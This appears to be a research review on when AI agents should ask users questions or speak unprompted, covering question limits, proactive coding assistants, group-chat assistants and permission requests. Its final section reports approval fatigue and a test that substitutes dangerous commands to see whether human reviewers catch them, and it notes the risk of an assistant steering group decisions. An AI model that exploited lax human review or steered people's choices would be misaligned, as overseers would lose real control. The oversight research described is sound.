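### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang's method measures the number and quality of questions separately. It defines an interruption as any optional request for the user's input after their opening message, whether for clarification, confirmation or a response to a suggestion. Requests that the shop's rules require, such as asking for proof of identity, don't count unless the same message also includes an optional request.

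Each interruption costs one unit of the user's attention, plus two surcharges:

cost = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)]

Here *r* is how easy the message is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how much the question was worth asking, from 0 to 10. A language model gives both ratings without seeing the user's reply. It gives a high *v* only if the answer is not already in the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it.

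A question rated 16 for ease and 8 for value therefore costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. An equally readable question about an address already on file might be rated 1 for value and cost 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 units. No question can cost more than 3 units.

The main test used 382 tasks in four areas: a shop's customer service, an airline, telephone support and online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the customers, who began with a general request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average. Zhang then limited them to one, two or three. Once an agent reached its limit, the software blocked further questions and instructed the agent to use its best judgment.

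| Limit per task | Cut in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes the limits look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the reward. In the last column, an agent allowed one question per task lost half of what it could have gained by asking.

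Whether to limit an agent's questions depends on how much users value their attention. Agents with unlimited questions earned an average reward of 49.4 points out of 100 and used about 4.4 units of the user's attention. A limit of three questions lowered the reward by 2.8 points and saved about 1.6 units, so the extra questions added roughly 1.8 points per unit, about half the average of 3.5 for the agents' questions. Users who would give up more than about 1.8 points of reward to save one unit of attention are better off with a limit.

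The best limit on questions also varied by model. When Zhang valued a unit of attention at three points, the three models that gained most from each unit did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. Giving every model the same limit will therefore hold back those that ask well.

Limits were less useful in a separate test on research questions. The user had 2 to 20 clues that the agent needed and revealed them one at a time. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 15.6% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points. An agent can't save much of the user's attention when the user has most of the information it needs.

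### Choosing which questions to keep

The table compares the policies on the four customer-service areas. The attention cost is scaled here so that 100 stands for 15 units, and the last two rows average the results for limits of one, two and three questions.

| Policy | Reward | Attention cost | Average value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Told to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
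| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Limit | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Limit, with questions checked against memory | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

Simply telling agents to ask sparingly saved only 16% of the attention cost.

In the last row, the agent reviews each question before sending it. It keeps a word-for-word record of everything the user has said and a summary of what it has found with its tools. A second call to the same model checks the proposed question against both, then approves it, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the agent already has the answer or can look it up. The review cut the attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the reward by less than a point. It removed 20% of the questions rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above.

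The review worked only with the memory. Without the memory, agents dropped good and bad questions alike and earned slightly less reward than agents that had a plain limit and took up the same amount of the user's attention. The review also added about 15,000 tokens of reading and writing per session, which is usually worthwhile to save a person's time.

Reviewing questions can also make an agent ask too little. On the shopping task, the agents sometimes mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences and blocked questions they should have asked. If a page offers a jacket in red and blue, the agent still doesn't know which colour the shopper wants. Zhang reduced the problem by making the agent give a reason and cite evidence for each block. This raised the reward by 5.2 points on the three models tested, but it did not help in early tests on the shop's customer service.

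To test whether the cost formula matches what people find tiring, Zhang had two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators picked the higher-cost conversation as the more tiring one 75% of the time (excluding ties), while guessing would have given 50%.

Most of that agreement came from the rated value of the questions, which alone matched the annotators 73.6% of the time. The number of words in the questions matched them only 56.7% of the time. Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. However, the annotators were reading simulated conversations rather than taking part in them, and a real user with a delayed flight might react differently to a third question.

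### Why the value-of-information gate saved nothing

Zhang's value-of-information gate did not save attention. Attention use was 30.7 with the gate and 29.5 for agents without a limit. This is only limited evidence against the rule that an agent should ask when the answer is worth more than the burden of asking, because the gate simplifies Dong and colleagues' method and omits much of it.

The full rule estimates how many points the user's answer would add to the result. The gate estimates only how much more confident the agent would become. It lists up to five interpretations of what the user needs, gives each a probability, and predicts how the probability of the most likely one would change after each possible reply. The agent asks if the expected rise is more than 0.27. The two calculations agree in a guessing game where every correct guess earns one point and every wrong one earns nothing,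 but most tasks aren't scored that way.

The robot at the cupboard shows the difference. Suppose a question costs 1 point and the nurse's answer is always right.

| Situation | Rise in certainty | Gate | Points gained by the answer | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure of room A, and a mistake loses 6 points | 0.4 | Ask | 2.4 | Ask |
| 60% sure of room A, and both patients need the same dressing | 0.4 | Ask | 0 | Don't ask |
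| 90% sure of room A, and a mistake loses 20 points | 0.1 | Don't ask | 2 | Ask |

The gate triggers a useless question in the second row and fails to trigger an important one in the third, because it doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake.

The gate's design in the test also let many questions through. It checked only clarifications, so confirmations and suggestions skipped it. In the customer-service conversations, if it rejected an agent's question and two rewritten versions, the agent could send the question anyway. Its estimates were also poor. In a sample of 3,445 reviews, 82% of the best questions passed the threshold, and the gate's estimates did not correlate with the value ratings for the questions it approved.

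Zhang then built a stricter gate that checked every optional question and enforced its refusals. Higher thresholds cut the number of questions per session from 3.40 to 1.73 or 0.44, but agents with a plain limit on questions still scored 3 to 4 points higher when they used the same amount of attention. When Zhang combined the gate with a limit, agents asked as often as with the limit alone, but their questions were worse. These follow-ups used only three GPT models. The results are evidence against choosing questions by their estimated rise in certainty, at least with estimates like these. They don't test the full rule, which did about as well as the best alternative or better in most of Dong and colleagues' tests.

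### Assistants that speak without being asked

Much of the evidence on unprompted remarks comes from programming assistants, because the software can detect what a person is typing and when their program fails. Pu and colleagues compared three versions of an assistant that ran on GPT-4. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, such as a budget tracker, using a different version for each. The first version responded only when the student wrote to it. The second also sent messages and changed the code unprompted, for example when the student finished a block of code or ran the program. The third did the same, but it also had a moving cursor that showed where it was working and could attach a conversation to a particular part of the code.

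| Version | How disruptive it felt (1 to 7) | Seconds to take in each response |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks when prompted | 1.56 | 34.5 |
| Speaks unprompted | 4.61 | 19.8 |
| Speaks unprompted and shows where it is working | 3.78 | 18.7 |

Students took in the unprompted assistants' responses faster, perhaps because the responses arrived when they were relevant. But the students didn't finish their programs any sooner, and they found both unprompted versions more disruptive than the one that waited for a prompt. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and local conversations eased the disruption, though the difference between the two unprompted versions' disruption ratings (4.61 and 3.78) could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

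Students engaged with 212 of the assistant's 398 unprompted actions, were disrupted by 48, and ignored or didn't notice 138. Pu and colleagues counted a disruption when a student turned to deal with the assistant, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or undid what it had done. Only 4 disruptions came while students were debugging, compared with 18 while they were writing planned code, although writing code accounted for less than one and a half times as many interactions as debugging. This is perhaps because a student who has just run a program is already waiting for feedback.

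The assistant was worst at recognising when someone had attention to spare. Pu and colleagues had it step in when a student stopped typing, assuming that an idle person has a low cognitive load. Students said they had usually stopped to think.

In *Need Help?* (released in 2024, published in 2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested how often such an assistant should speak. Sixty-five students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three versions that made suggestions. The standard version waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and spoke at most once every 20 seconds, but it spoke immediately if the student's program failed. It showed up to three one-line summaries, which the student could open. A second version could also preview a change in the student's code. A third, "persistent" version waited only five seconds between suggestions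 and showed five at a time.

| Version | Rise in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| Standard with preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

Students got more of the work right with all three versions of the assistant, but fewer than half liked the persistent one, which some called distracting or annoying. They opened more suggestions per task from the persistent version than from the standard one (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1), though neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also removed some guidance from the persistent version's instructions, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent.

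It is also unclear how much of the gain over ordinary chat came from the unprompted suggestions, because the assistants that made them could see the student's code and the ordinary one couldn't. The preference results are better evidence about how often to make suggestions, since all three suggesting versions could see the code.

Students in Chen and colleagues' study mostly welcomed suggestions during pauses, while those in Pu and colleagues' study didn't. The way the help arrived may explain the difference. A one-line summary in a side panel is easy to leave for later, but a change to the code someone is thinking about is not. Horvitz and Apacible's early system likewise assigned a lower interruption cost to a small silent picture than to a full alert with the same news.

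Both experiments gave students set tasks for an hour or two. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional programmers doing their own work for five days. They added a feature to an editor made by the software company JetBrains, where several of the researchers work. It could offer suggestions on code quality at three moments, for a total of 229 offers:

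- After a programmer committed code, which means saving a finished set of changes to the project's history, it offered a review. Programmers accepted 52% of these 155 offers.
- When a programmer gave the editor's AI a vague instruction, it offered help with it. They accepted 46% of these 35 offers, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%.
- When a programmer rejected a change the AI had made, it offered an alternative. They accepted 31% of these 39 offers and dismissed 62%.

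Iqbal and Bailey's participants resumed work fastest when they were interrupted between two major parts of a task, and a commit is one such boundary. A programmer who has just rejected a change is still in the middle of a part, and one programmer said the offers at that point felt "like advertisement". Accepting an offer meant only that the programmer opened the suggestion, and only 27% of the programmers considered the suggestions reliable.

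Kuo and colleagues also found that programmers took 45.4 seconds to accept or copy code the assistant had suggested unprompted, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had asked for help. These figures are weak evidence that unprompted help saves time overall, because they leave out time spent on suggestions the programmers rejected, and people may ask for help mainly with harder problems.

### Does the decision to speak need a language model?

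An assistant that can speak at any moment must repeatedly decide whether to speak. If it checks every 15 seconds, it makes 240 decisions an hour, and using a language model for each one is slow and expensive. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a much smaller model instead.

Their model represents a person's activity on a computer as a network. Each event, such as editing a file or opening a web page, links to the events before and after it and to the files, pages and programs involved. If someone edits the same script five times, all five events link to that script. For each new event, the model estimates the probability that the person would welcome help and scores how relevant each linked item is. If the probability is at least 0.5, a language model uses the recent activity and the scored items to write a suggestion.

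The small model took 11 milliseconds to make a decision on a server. Two language models that Liu and colleagues had trained to answer yes or no took 40 and 79 milliseconds, and one that had to write out a suggestion first took almost four seconds. Given one moment that called for help and one that didn't, the small model scored the first higher 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the best language model. It was less good at recognising moments when any suggestion would be unwelcome, at 63.9% compared with 59.7% for the best language model and 50% for guessing.

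Liu and colleagues then used the small model to control 14 language models and scored the suggestions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls if an assistant makes unwanted suggestions or misses chances to help. The average score rose by 16.7 points. Without the small model, Qwen3-8B took 99% of the chances to help, but only 15% of its suggestions were good, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed about half of the chances. The small model made both of their scores much higher, but raised GPT-5.4's by only 3.1 points.

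Knowing which file or page the person cared about contributed more to the gain than choosing when to speak. When Liu and colleagues let the language models speak after every event but kept the list of relevant items, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. When they kept the timing and replaced the list with random items, it fell by 8.6. A language model wasn't needed to decide when to speak on this test, but the language models compared on timing were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The test also used recorded activity, so nobody was interrupted.

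### Speaking up in a group

A remark in a group chat takes the attention of everyone who reads it. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant should stay silent in a group unless the collaboration is breaking down. It lists eight kinds of breakdown, including conflicting goals, a plan with no owner or deadline, a forgotten constraint, and a discussion that keeps repeating itself. The assistant checks for these at each turn. If it finds one that the group isn't already fixing, it follows a short set of instructions for that kind of problem. In a repetitive discussion, for example, it might name the undecided point and suggest a way to settle it.

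Yang and colleagues tested this on 3,244 points in conversations, mostly from software projects and meetings, 800 of them synthetic. Half were labeled "stay silent" and half "speak". They compared ProACT with direct chat, in which the same language models reply directly. With GPT-5.4, direct chat replied at every point labeled "stay silent", and ProACT replied at 39.3% of them. Another language model, acting as judge, approved of ProACT's choices at 89.6% of these points, against 65.2% for direct chat. At points labeled "speak", ProACT's messages scored 3.99 out of 5, against 3.49 for direct chat.

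Direct chat is a weak baseline because its task was to write the next message. An assistant told to speak only when necessary would have been a fairer comparison. The equal split between silence and speech also makes it hard to see how often ProACT would intrude on an ordinary conversation. If only 5 turns in 100 called for a remark, ProACT would speak on about 37 of the other 95, at the rate in the test. If the judge's standards are right, about 10 of the choices on those 95 turns would be inappropriate.

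ProACT also stayed silent at some points labelled "speak", but the judge accepted 83.5% of these silences, often because people were already answering one another. This suggests that the right moment to speak is partly a matter of opinion. The conversations couldn't continue after the assistant spoke, so the test can't show whether a remark helped. Yang and colleagues warn that in a real group, people might start to defer to the assistant, or it might steer their decisions through the facts it mentions.

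### When people stop reading

Simulated customers read the fifth question as carefully as the first, but real people may close the window, ignore the message or click "yes" without reading it. Real people also vary in how they answer, which can change the results. In one of Zhang's side tests, GPT-6-Astra with memory review and a one-question limit gained 11.7 points when the simulated customers revealed only what it asked for, but lost 2.5 points when they followed their original instructions.

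In Kuo and colleagues' field study, the number of computers using the assistant fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, while the share of offers that people accepted stayed about the same. The steady acceptance rate may mean that people stayed interested, or that those who disliked the assistant stopped using it and only the keener ones remained. Some people may also have had less work to do in the editor. The data were anonymous, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart. People may also ignore a message because they are busy. Programmers in Kuo and colleagues' earlier interviews often turned down a suggestion because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of it.

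In the trial of GOMA, people learned to ignore a talkative rival system, and they can learn to ignore requests for permission too. An assistant that can delete files or publish code may ask before each step. Bansal and colleagues note that such communication lets people correct misunderstandings before an agent does something irreversible. It works only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of Claude Code, an AI programming agent, stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests, which it calls "approval fatigue".

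Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands were probably safe. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users read them more closely, though they may also have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a command.

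A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a harmless request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have reached more of them, which could explain some of the drop. The testers also had less to lose because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly.

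A permission request is useful only to the extent that the user's answer depends on what the assistant is asking to do. A user who approves everything gives the assistant no information but still spends time on each request. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds, a user who is asked about every command spends about 83 minutes answering requests for every dangerous command that comes up.

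| Share of dangerous commands the user catches | Time spent on requests for each one caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 hours |
| 13.6% | 10 hours |
| 5% | 28 hours |

Ten hours may still be well spent if the command would have erased a company's database. But each needless request makes users less likely to read the next important one carefully, and none of the cost formulas in this section include that loss. Zhang's main results also leave out confirmations that the rules require, which are the most like permission requests.

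According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. An assistant that asks too often can therefore lead users to stop it from asking at all, even about important commands.

Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking about each step. Users should pay more attention to requests when they are rarer, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. An assistant that asks only about serious matters therefore also has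 to make clear that those questions are not routine.
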